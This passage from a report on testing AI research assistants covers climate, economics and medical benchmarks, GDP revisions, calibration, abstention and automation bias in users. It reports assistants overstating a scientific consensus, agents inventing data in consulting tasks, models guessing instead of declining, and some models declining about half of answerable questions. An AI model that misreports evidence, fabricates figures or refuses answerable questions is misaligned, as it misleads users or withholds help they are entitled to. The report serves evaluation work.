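| 2,000–2,500 m | 2.3% | 8.5 °C | 7.3 °C too warm |
| 3,000–3,500 m | 0.6% | 12.4 °C | 10.9 °C too warm |
| Above 4,000 m | 1.5% | 11.3 °C | 9.5 °C too warm |

Combining the altitude bands into two groups gives an error of about 2.2 °C below 1,500 m and 8.9 °C above it, so the overall figure of 3.5 °C describes neither group well. Some of the mountain error may come from the question, which named the nearest town. That town is often in a valley, so an answer could be right for the town but too warm for the point on the map. Even so, leaving out the town names increased errors by an average of 27%.

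The researchers also asked how much July temperatures had risen between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's average across all the points was 0.96 °C, close to ERA5's 1.05 °C, but where it put the warming had almost no correlation with where the warming had occurred. A test of the global average alone would have missed this.

An assistant with search could look up these temperatures, so the errors don't predict how it would perform. The mountain questions would still be a good test of whether it does so, because answers from memory will probably be several degrees too warm.

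### Climate assistants that search

Few tests from 2026 cover climate assistants with search or access to the IPCC's reports. None of the tests discussed here measures how often assistants answer real users' questions wrongly, as judged by climate scientists.

The most informative study is a case study in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen climate scientists used a Gemini-based assistant to write a report on the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat north. The assistant could search the web and about 1,660 papers on the subject.

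Its draft still claimed a scientific consensus that the circulation was weakening, driven significantly by human activity. The scientists changed this to say that it "may have weakened" since the mid-20th century. They also added missing evidence which suggested that the circulation had been more stable than previously thought. Buck and colleagues say the scientists lowered the confidence in another claim from medium to low, but the claim changed too. The draft rated as medium confidence the claim that the circulation had weakened since pre-industrial times, and the final version rated as low confidence the claim that human activity alone had caused a long-term decline.

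The study reports that 93.9% of the draft's sentences survived in the final report, but this figure doesn't measure accuracy. A sentence counted as surviving if its theme did, and the false claim of consensus seems to have counted. The study covered one topic, had no control group, and used co-authors as participants. It shows that an assistant with the right papers can still overstate their conclusions, but not how often this happens.

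Other tests are small or measure something else. *Beyond Vector Search* (2026) compares two ways of retrieving passages, using 22 questions about five papers. The papers' authors wrote the questions, which should make the expected answers reliable, but a score of 18 out of 22 would be consistent with true accuracy anywhere from about 61% to 93%. *CMIP-Forge* (2026) describes an agent that searches papers and analyses climate model output. It demonstrates the agent on seven problems but doesn't measure retrieval accuracy, because nobody has yet labelled which documents in the agent's collection are relevant to which questions.

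*ClimAgent* (2026) reports scores for an agent on open-ended climate analysis. With GPT-4o, the agent may have done almost as well on problems from 2025 as on problems from 2000–2024. Its overall score fell from 8.92 on the older problems to 8.47 on the newer ones, but the average of its four component scores fell only from 8.59 to 8.51. GPT-4o alone scored 6.29 on the older problems and 6.55 on the newer ones.

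*Unfolding the Interdisciplinary Complexities of Climate Science* (2026) uses a weaker method, scoring a climate model's answers partly by how closely their meaning resembles IPCC text. A program finds the passages most similar to the answer and averages their similarity scores, whether or not those passages address the user's question. An answer about the wrong region could therefore score well by resembling a passage about that region. The collection also includes older IPCC reports, so outdated statements could match passages in them.

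Larger benchmarks exist for language models. *MMClima* (Sheikh, Abid and colleagues, 2026) has 104,902 questions, most of them generated from Wikipedia articles and YouTube transcripts and then validated by people. Some answers are still doubtful. For example, one question treats it as a fact that tropical cyclones form only in the tropics near the equator, but some form outside the tropics and almost none form within a few degrees of the equator.

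Benchmark questions can also differ from the ones people ask. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared about 6,000 climate questions that people had put to chatbots with those in ClimaQA, a benchmark based on textbooks. About 60% of ClimaQA's questions asked for a fact, a share roughly 40 percentage points higher than among users' questions. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing, and they asked much more about policy and energy, which ClimaQA barely covers.

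The topics in the IPCC's sixth assessment matched people's questions much better, so testers could use it to write more realistic questions. They would still need other standards for judging advice. An IPCC report can help them check whether an answer about a sea wall uses a sound projection of sea level, but whether a town should build the wall also depends on its cost and what it would protect.

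## What would show that answers in economics are right?

Economics has official statistics and thousands of empirical studies, but no body like the IPCC that regularly assesses all the evidence. What a tester should mark an answer against depends on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Example | What to mark the answer against |
|---|---|---|
| Published statistic | How fast did the US economy grow last quarter? | The official figure available on the day of the answer |
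| Empirical effect | Did a subsidy lead more people in one province to buy health insurance? | Studies of that province |
| Contested interpretation | Do minimum wages reduce employment? | A list of the main findings, agreed beforehand |
| Forecast | How fast will the US economy grow next quarter? | The official figure, once it exists |

Real questions often combine different kinds of claims. Someone who asks whether next year's rise in the minimum wage will reduce employment wants a forecast, but the forecast depends on how past rises affected employment, which is disputed. A tester should split the answer into claims and grade each kind separately.

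### Which version of a statistic is right?

In *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on 29 October, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4%. Four weeks later, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), it raised the figure to 4.3%, mainly because of higher estimates of investment and consumer spending. Economists call these versions vintages. An assistant that answered "3.4%" on 1 November was right, but the same answer on 1 December was out of date unless it was labelled as the first estimate.

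The 4.3% isn't final either. *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 23 December as the date of the third estimate, and revisions can continue after that. BEA's estimate of growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 fell from 0.7% in the second estimate to 0.5% in the third, according to *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). By November 2026 the figure was 0.2%, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

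An assistant can also give the right number but cite a source for the wrong year. BEA's first estimate of growth for the third quarter of 2025, in *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025), was also 4.3%. If an assistant cited that release for growth in 2026, the number would be correct and the link would lead to an official page, so a tester would notice the mistake only by checking the period.

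*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) found that the US government revises each GDP figure an average of 10.3 times, each consumer price inflation figure 5.0 times and each unemployment figure 1.9 times. The inflation revisions are very small, however. A fixed answer key will therefore stay accurate much longer for unemployment or inflation than for GDP.

Testers can look up old vintages of economic data in archives such as the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's real-time data set, which *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) uses to reconstruct what policymakers knew at the time. The right vintage depends on the question. Someone who asks how fast the economy grew probably wants the latest figure, while someone who asks why the central bank acted as it did needs the figure its officials had then. The benchmark in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) marks answers about economic facts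 against the first published values. This suits a test of what models remember from a particular time, but it would penalise an assistant for correctly giving a revised figure.

A complete answer states the number, the period, the unit, whether the figure is adjusted for inflation, and the vintage. Growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, for example, means that output rose by about 1.1% over the three months. The same BEA release gives growth of 6.2% before adjusting for inflation.

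### Tests on company accounts and consulting tasks

Many answers in economics require an assistant to find several figures and calculate with them. In *FINDEEPRESEARCH*, Zhu, Ng and colleagues (2025) tested these skills on company finances. They asked 16 systems, including six deep research agents, for reports on 64 listed companies in eight markets. Each report had 247 items to mark, or 15,808 across all the companies.

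The best of the 16 systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 37.9 out of 100. The highest score by any system was 59.5 for finding facts, 44.6 for calculations, 44.8 for summarising patterns and 20.3 for interpretation. Yet seven systems followed the required format perfectly, so a report's professional look was weak evidence that it was accurate.

A missing figure scored zero, as a wrong one did, so a score of 37.9 doesn't mean that 62% of what the agent wrote was false. Language models did most of the marking and drafted the reference reports, although financial experts checked those reports in two rounds. Newer systems have since replaced the ones tested.

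In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) planted traps in the documents for 70 management consulting tasks. In one task, a call centre's average call lasted 6.8 minutes, and a presentation listed an average of 5.5 for the best centres. A footnote in another file corrected the 5.5 to 6.2, because the lower figure left out complex calls, training and coaching. An agent that missed the footnote would report a gap of 1.3 minutes instead of 0.6.

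Former consultants scored the answers from 0 to 3 on five criteria and marked them against about 15 yes-or-no checks per task. An acceptable answer needed an average score of at least 2.5, no zeros, and a pass on at least 80% of the checks. OpenAI's agent met this standard on 15.7% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each met it on 12.9%. On 45 of the 70 tasks, no agent gave an acceptable answer.

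Missed traps don't seem to be the main reason for the low scores. A language model sorted the markers' comments and found calculation errors that affected later results in 96 of the 210 answers, invented data in 81, and missed traps in 47. These counts are rough because a simpler program often sorted the same comments differently.

Neither test covers national economies or the effects of policies, so the scores don't show how often answers in economics are right. They do give reason to doubt that an agent will read a table, notice a footnote and finish a calculation correctly. Economists could use the same method to test for these errors. For example, they could give an agent both of BEA's releases for the third quarter of 2026, with the older one first, and see which figure it uses.

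### EconCausal and results that don't transfer

Answers about empirical effects are harder to mark because the same policy can have different effects in different places. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) collects 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a cause, an outcome, a setting and one of four results: a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect, or mixed effects.

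Language models extracted the findings and filtered out doubtful ones. Three economics professors, two of whom co-wrote the paper, then checked a sample of 206. They approved 86.6% of the sampled findings that had passed the filter and rated the direction of the effect as at least mostly correct in 97.6% of the whole sample. Errors in the answer key are therefore unlikely to explain large differences in scores.

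In the first test, 19 models predicted the result of a study from its cause, outcome and setting. The best reached about 84%. The second test added the result of a related study from another setting. One question, for instance, gives a finding about subsidies and insurance take-up from an experiment in Jiangxi, China, and asks about the same relationship on CommCare, a subsidised insurance exchange. The models' average accuracy depended heavily on whether the two studies had the same result:

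| | Same result (291 pairs) | Different results (124 pairs) | All 415 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the related study | 83.3% | 55.8% | 75.1% |
| With the related study | 87.7% | 44.3% | 74.8% |
| Always copying the related study's result | 100% | 0% | 70.1% |

When the results differed, the models repeated the related study's result in 44.1% of cases, almost exactly as often as they gave the right answer. In 50 of the 124 pairs, one study found an increase and the other a decrease. In the rest, at least one study found no significant effect or mixed effects.

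When Lee and colleagues supplied an unrelated study instead, accuracy fell by about 4 points whether or not the original pair had agreed. A related study improved accuracy when its result applied, but when it didn't, accuracy fell much more than with an unrelated study. Having more text to read therefore doesn't fully explain the models' loss of accuracy.

### Why the average conceals these failures

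The related study raised accuracy by about 4 points in the larger group and lowered it by nearly 12 in the smaller one. These effects almost cancelled out, so the related study appears to have made no difference if you look only at the overall figures, 75.1% and 74.8%.

A high average is also easy to get when 70% of the pairs have the same result. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini all scored 76.4% overall, but 47.6%, 41.9% and 28.2% on the pairs with different results. If half of the pairs had different results, the 19 models' average would fall from 75% to 66%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 80.6% of the pairs with different results right, so not all models have this weakness.

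The models have a similar problem with null effects, where a study finds no significant change, but the averages don't show it. Across the tests, the models were right for 77.6% of increases, 64.0% of decreases, 35.2% of mixed effects and only 19.2% of null effects, which is below the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four options.

Suppose that 100 findings include 60 increases, 30 decreases, five null effects and five mixed effects. At those rates, a model would be right about 68% of the time, and getting every null effect wrong would lower that by only one percentage point. Giving the four kinds of result equal weight would lower the 68% to 49%. A government deciding whether to pay for a programme needs to know whether the programme probably has no effect, so a tester should report accuracy on null effects separately.

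When a study finds no effect, a model that predicted an increase may be marked wrong even though it was right about the policy, because a small study can fail to detect a real effect. The labels also leave out the size of an effect. A 0.1% fall in employment and a 5% fall would both count as a decrease, although the larger fall would matter much more to a minister.

### Would search solve the problem?

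*EconCausal* tests whether models can predict published results without searching. An AI research assistant could look up the study, so these scores aren't its error rates. But when nobody has studied the user's setting, the assistant has to decide whether a finding from elsewhere applies, and the second test measures this. Search could make the answer worse if the assistant finds a relevant study and applies it too broadly, just as irrelevant passages sometimes made answers worse in medicine.

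Misreading a study would cause further errors. In a third test, Lee and colleagues deliberately gave the models the wrong result for the related study. Average accuracy was 63.7% for the commercial models and 50.1% for the open-weight models.

People may find these questions difficult too. The three economists who had checked the findings each answered ten questions per test. When given a related study, they got 70.0% right, compared with 68.9% for the commercial models on the same questions. Thirty answers are too few for a reliable comparison. Even if the answers were independent, the economists' true accuracy could be from about 52% to 83%. They also answered some questions outside their own fields.

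A more realistic test would let the assistant search but block the study that contains the answer. The tester could then check whether the assistant names the setting of each study it relies on and warns that the effect may differ in the user's setting.

### How to score a question that economists dispute

A single study can't provide the right answer to a contested question, because another good study may have found the opposite. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses minimum wages as an example. Someone with a market-oriented view would expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring by raising labour costs, while someone who favours government intervention might expect it to sustain hiring by increasing demand or improving how workers are matched to jobs.

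The researchers used four language models to identify 1,056 *EconCausal* findings on which these two views predict different results. They then tested 20 models on these findings. Average accuracy was 70.3% when the published result matched the interventionist view and 59.8% when it matched the market-oriented one. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on the interventionist results, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate on the market-oriented ones.

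The gap may come from guessing rather than ideological bias. Of the published results that agreed with one of the two views, 57.7% agreed with the interventionist one, so a model that gave the more common answer when unsure would also do better on that side. The gap was still 9.5 points after the researchers matched the questions by topic and difficulty, but matching doesn't rule out this kind of guessing. Scoring the two sides separately revealed a difference that a single accuracy figure would have missed.

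A tester can apply the same idea to full answers. Before seeing any, economists who disagree about minimum wages would list the findings that a good answer should report. Markers could then use a method from Zhu and colleagues, who divide a reference answer into three to five key claims and measure the share that the system's answer covers. Suppose that the economists list eight findings, five of little or no job loss and three of clear losses:

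| Invented example | Little or no job loss | Clear job losses | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 63% |
| Answer B | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 63% |

The overall scores are equal, but Answer A leaves out every finding of clear losses. Reporting the two groups separately shows this. Separate reporting is also stricter than the test for one-sided answers in *DeepTRACE*, which an answer can pass by including one sentence for the other side.

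If the three studies that found losses had serious flaws, the economists should remove them from the list or require the answer to mention the flaws. A finding should count as covered only if the answer includes the size of the rise, the workers studied and how long the study followed them. An effect on teenagers in restaurants may not apply to all workers.

The economists should mark each answer's conclusion separately. They can agree in advance on the strongest conclusion that the evidence supports in each direction, and fail any answer that goes further. If they can't agree, an answer should pass only if it reports the disagreement. They shouldn't mark an answer's position on whether a government should raise the minimum wage, because that depends partly on how people weigh higher pay for some workers against lost jobs for others.

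Testers can also ask leading questions that push in opposite directions, such as "Why do minimum wages destroy jobs?" and "Why don't minimum wages destroy jobs?" A fair assistant may change its emphasis but should report largely the same evidence both times.

### Scoring forecasts

Testing forecasts on past data can mislead, because a model may remember the outcome or find it online. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by collecting forecasts before each official release. Four agents with web search made hourly forecasts of 16 US indicators, such as GDP, inflation and unemployment, for periods from November 2025 to March 2026.

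The researchers compared the agents with the median forecast of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg. They converted each agent's departure from that median into a predicted movement in share prices, and compared it with what share prices did around the release:

score = (economists' squared error − agent's squared error) ÷ (economists' squared error + agent's squared error)

A positive score means the agent did better than the economists. GPT-5 scored +0.004, effectively a tie, and the other three agents did slightly worse than the economists. Consumer prices, retail sales and a second measure of inflation accounted for 87% of the average agent's shortfall.

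The score gives more weight to the indicators that move markets, but good and bad forecasters get similar scores because share prices also move for reasons that even a perfect economic forecast can't predict. If surprises in the data explained 10% of the variation in share prices around releases, an agent that forecast every indicator perfectly would score only about 0.05. For a user who wants to know next month's inflation, the agent's average error in percentage points, shown beside the economists' error, would be more informative.

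Comparing agents with the economists also shows whether the agents improve on the economists' forecasts when they disagree. In a later test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a single agent's forecasts were further from the economists' median than the official figures were, and they differed from it in the right direction only 38% of the time. A team of agents that checked each other's work stayed much closer to the median and got the direction right 54% of the time. The team scored +0.020 and the single agent −0.080.

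Tests of forecasts should also specify which estimate will be used to score them, because economic figures are revised. *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (Santos, 2026) reports that economists expected the second estimate of GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 to be 3.5%. They were wrong by 0.8 points, but a tester who used the first estimate by mistake would put the error at only 0.1. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) reports a forecast of 2.9% for the fourth quarter. Anyone testing an assistant on the same question should record its forecast, the date and the estimate that will be used to score it before BEA publishes its first figure for that quarter. GDP provides only four such tests a year, so testers need to include other indicators or wait several years for a useful sample.

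## Can users tell when the tool is wrong?

An error does no harm if the user finds it before acting on it. How many errors cause trouble therefore depends on the person as well as the tool:

errors that get through = errors the tool makes × share that the user misses

In an invented example, a tool gets 90 of 100 answers right, and its wary user catches nine of the ten errors, so one gets through. The user switches to a tool that gets 98 right, relaxes, and catches only one error in five, so on average 1.6 errors get through. The second tool makes a fifth as many errors, so it is riskier only because the share of errors the user misses has risen more than fivefold, from 10% to 80%.

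People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for a target in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Total misses still fell, from about 3.5 to 0.3 per 100 pictures, because there were far fewer targets to miss. A more accurate tool is therefore usually safer if its users keep looking for errors, and the danger is that they will more or less stop.

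### Stated confidence and the Brier score

A tool can help users decide which answers to check by giving a confidence level with each one. A tool is well calibrated if its confidence levels match how often its answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers it marks "80% confident" are correct.

The Brier score measures how far the stated confidence is from what happened:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

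The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Here are three invented tools that each answer ten questions and get seven right:

| Tool | Stated confidence | Right answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% on all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.27 |
| B | 70% on all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.21 |
| C | 100% on five, 40% on the other five | 5 of 5 and 2 of 5 | 0.12 |

Tool A is so overconfident that putting 50% on every answer would have improved its score to 0.25. Tool B is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so a user can't tell from the confidence which three are wrong. Tool C is also perfectly calibrated, and all its errors are among the five answers marked 40%, so a user could find them by checking that half of the answers.

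The Brier score squares each gap, so overconfidence on one answer can't cancel out underconfidence on another, as it did in Gemini's average score on the IPCC's confidence labels. But ten answers are far too few for a reliable test. Even a tool whose "90%" is exactly right will get eight or fewer out of ten correct about 26% of the time. With 100 answers marked 90%, the margin of error is still about 6 points.

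Users can also try a cruder test, which is to ask the same question twice. An answer that changes between runs, as Elicit's search results sometimes have, is worth checking.

### Declining to answer

Abstention means declining to answer when the evidence or knowledge is insufficient. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tested how often models abstain. They used 6,000 difficult short-answer questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if they were confident.

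One question asked for the energy content of a ton of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units to one decimal place. The right answer was 24.8. A language model grading the replies marked "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply saying it wasn't certain without a reliable source as not attempted.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" leaves out the correct answers:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

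This rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it answered wrongly, partially or not at all. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

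### Why 59% doesn't mean that most answers are wrong

The hallucination rate is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. To get that share, it has to be multiplied by the share of questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on 42% × 11%, or about 5% of them. The same calculation works for other models. The accuracy figure for Claude in this table comes from its published hallucination rate and its net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong:

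| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |

The last column doesn't account for partly correct answers, so its figures may be slightly too high. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so it probably got at least 65% right. If so, it answered at most 21% of the questions incorrectly, far below 59%.

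The last column matters most to someone reading an answer, and the hallucination rate can be a poor guide to it. In the 2025 tests by Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 81%, but Haiku got only 16% of the questions right and GPT-5 got 39%. By the same calculation, about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's, even though Haiku declined to answer far more often.

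The rate also depends on the questions. In September 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 15% for Argon. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised ambiguous or faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the new set, Argon's rate was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. Perhaps Argon had been guessing on the faulty questions, or Google had updated the model.

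Less information is available about individual domains. In 2025, models from three companies led in the six domains, so users have reason to choose a model by its results in their own field. The current results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, compares models' net scores within each domain. These scores can help a hospital find the leading model in health, but they don't distinguish guessing from lack of knowledge.

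These figures don't measure the error rate of AI research assistants, which can look facts up. The tendency to guess still matters because a model that fails to detect a gap in its knowledge may not search, as often happened with GLM-5.1 on difficult medical questions.

### How sure should a tool be before it answers?

A tool that declines to answer too often isn't much use. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested what models knew about people, places and other subjects. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined more often. Other models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined to answer about half of the questions. The researchers suggest that a model which declines should at least tell the user where they might find a reliable answer.

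How often a tool should decline depends on the cost of a mistake. AA-Omniscience's net score adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong one and gives nothing for declining. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

This is positive when *p* is above 50%, so a model tuned to maximise the score would answer whenever it was more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right one does good, it should answer only when

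*p* > *k* ÷ (*k* + 1)

For a drug dose where *k* is 19, the threshold is 95%. A student looking for seminar reading might accept 50%. A developer that serves both could let users choose the threshold, or show each answer with its confidence and let users decide whether to rely on it. Either approach works only if the confidence is well calibrated.

### Members of the public using chatbots for medical advice

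A good answer can still fail to help the person who asked for it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), an Oxford-led team of Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. The participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use.

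| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using chatbots did no better than the control group. A hospital that had seen only the models' score of 94.9% would have expected the chatbot users to do much better.

The conversations help explain the gap. The models working alone were given the whole scenario, but many participants left out important details when describing it to the chatbots. Even so, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, about twice as often as participants named one at the end. Some of the gap therefore came from missing details, but a good deal more arose after the chatbot had given a useful answer. Chatbots usually suggested more than one condition, and participants had to decide which to keep.

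In one case, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Neither could have noticed the inconsistency, because each saw only one answer.

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice. The participants were also acting out a scenario, so they couldn't report a symptom that wasn't in the text and had less reason to worry. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often people would get the wrong advice today, but much stronger evidence that testing a model alone can't replace testing people using it. When the team replaced the participants with language models playing patients, these simulated users did better than the real ones, so they can't replace testing with people either.

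### Trials with doctors

Doctors can judge medical advice better than the public can, but early results with them were also disappointing. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with access and 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access.

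Doctors gained more from working with AI in a later trial that changed how the two worked together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians and a customised GPT system diagnose each case separately. The system then listed where the two opinions agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the two combined approaches could have been due to chance.

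A tool can also stay in the background until it finds a possible mistake. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares clinicians with and without such a tool across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. There was no clear difference in patient outcomes. OpenAI supplied the model and helped to run the study. The tool's design avoids the risk that clinicians will simply adopt its answer, because they make their own decision before seeing it.

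### When the advice is wrong

Those trials measured average performance. To find out whether professionals catch errors, researchers have to plant errors in the tool's output. People's tendency to accept automated advice over their own judgment is called automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

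| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct. Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half of the time. A hospital that looked only at cases with correct suggestions might think experience made no difference.

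Mammography software isn't an AI research assistant, and it gives no sources for a radiologist to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested language-model advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. Both groups could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, but the researchers had planted errors in three of the cases for one group. That group scored 73.3% on average, and the other scored 84.9%.

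The gap of about 12 points understates the effect of a bad recommendation. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, the doctors lost about 23 points on those. All the doctors had taken a course in using AI that covered evaluating its output critically, so a short warning on a website is unlikely to be enough. But in real use, people would soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong half the time, and six cases gave these doctors little chance to learn how unreliable it was.

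### Do links lead people to check?

Unlike the mammography software, AI research assistants let users open the sources. Few people seem to do so in ordinary searches. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. When a results page had an AI summary, participants clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits. Many of those searches were probably trivial, and a doctor choosing a treatment would have more reason to click.

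Citations may reassure users who never check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Voters in Search Arena similarly rewarded irrelevant citations. People who checked the citations in Ding and Facciani's study trusted the answers less.

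Sources can still help people reject wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely less on wrong answers, as did contradictions within an explanation.

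The two experiments are compatible, because the first measured trust and the second measured whether people used the answer. Careful readers can use a link to find a mistake, but other readers may feel more confident just because the link is there. Developers can measure how often users of their own product open a source, although a click doesn't show that the user found the relevant passage. Elicit's highlighted quotations may lead users to check more often because checking takes less time.

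Marking the doubtful parts of an answer may help users notice errors more than giving every claim a link. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked people to choose between cars. Those who used a language model decided faster than those who used a search engine and were about as accurate on routine questions, but they often accepted the model's figures when these were wrong. Colouring the figures according to the model's confidence helped people notice the errors. The colours would have been little help if the figures were wrong but the model's confidence in them had been high.

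### What checking costs

Checking claims takes time, which is the main thing these tools are supposed to save. Suppose an assistant saves a researcher 120 minutes by writing a report with 40 claims, four of which are wrong. Opening a source, finding the passage and comparing it with the claim takes four minutes. Six of the claims, such as the size of the main effect, could change the researcher's decision. If those six are as error-prone as the rest, they contain 0.6 errors on average.

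| What the researcher checks | Minutes spent | Minutes still saved | Errors found, on average | Errors left in the six key claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ten random claims | 40 | 80 | 1 | 0.45 |
| The six key claims | 24 | 96 | 0.6 | 0 |
| All 40 claims | 160 | −40 | 4 | 0 |

Checking everything takes more time than the tool saved. The tool would still save time overall only if each check took less than three minutes (120 minutes divided by 40 checks). A faster way to find the supporting passage could therefore help this researcher more than a small improvement in accuracy.

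The random sample has a 70% chance of including at least one error, which would warn the researcher that the report needs more work, but on average it misses three of the four errors. It is therefore a poor way to correct a single report, though it is reasonable for judging a tool over many reports.

Checking the six key claims takes the least time and best protects the decision, provided that the researcher has picked the right six, which may be hard at the start of a project. With a well-calibrated tool, the researcher could instead check only the claims it marks as doubtful. If those made up half of the claims and included all four errors, as with tool C, the researcher could find every error in 80 minutes and still save 40.

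Whether a single claim is worth checking depends on this comparison:

chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of the check

When 10% of claims are wrong, a four-minute check saves time on average if an error would waste more than 40 minutes. When 1% are wrong, that threshold rises to 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours, so people who check a more accurate tool less often are not always being careless. But a claim that could lead to 1,000 hours of wasted work is worth checking even if only one claim in 10,000 is wrong.

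The table assumes that researchers spot every error in the claims they check. It also counts only errors in what the report contains. Finding omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM medical tests, takes a separate search. If that search took 20 minutes, the researcher who checked the six key claims would still save 76 of the original 120 minutes.

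## How should a developer test performance by domain?

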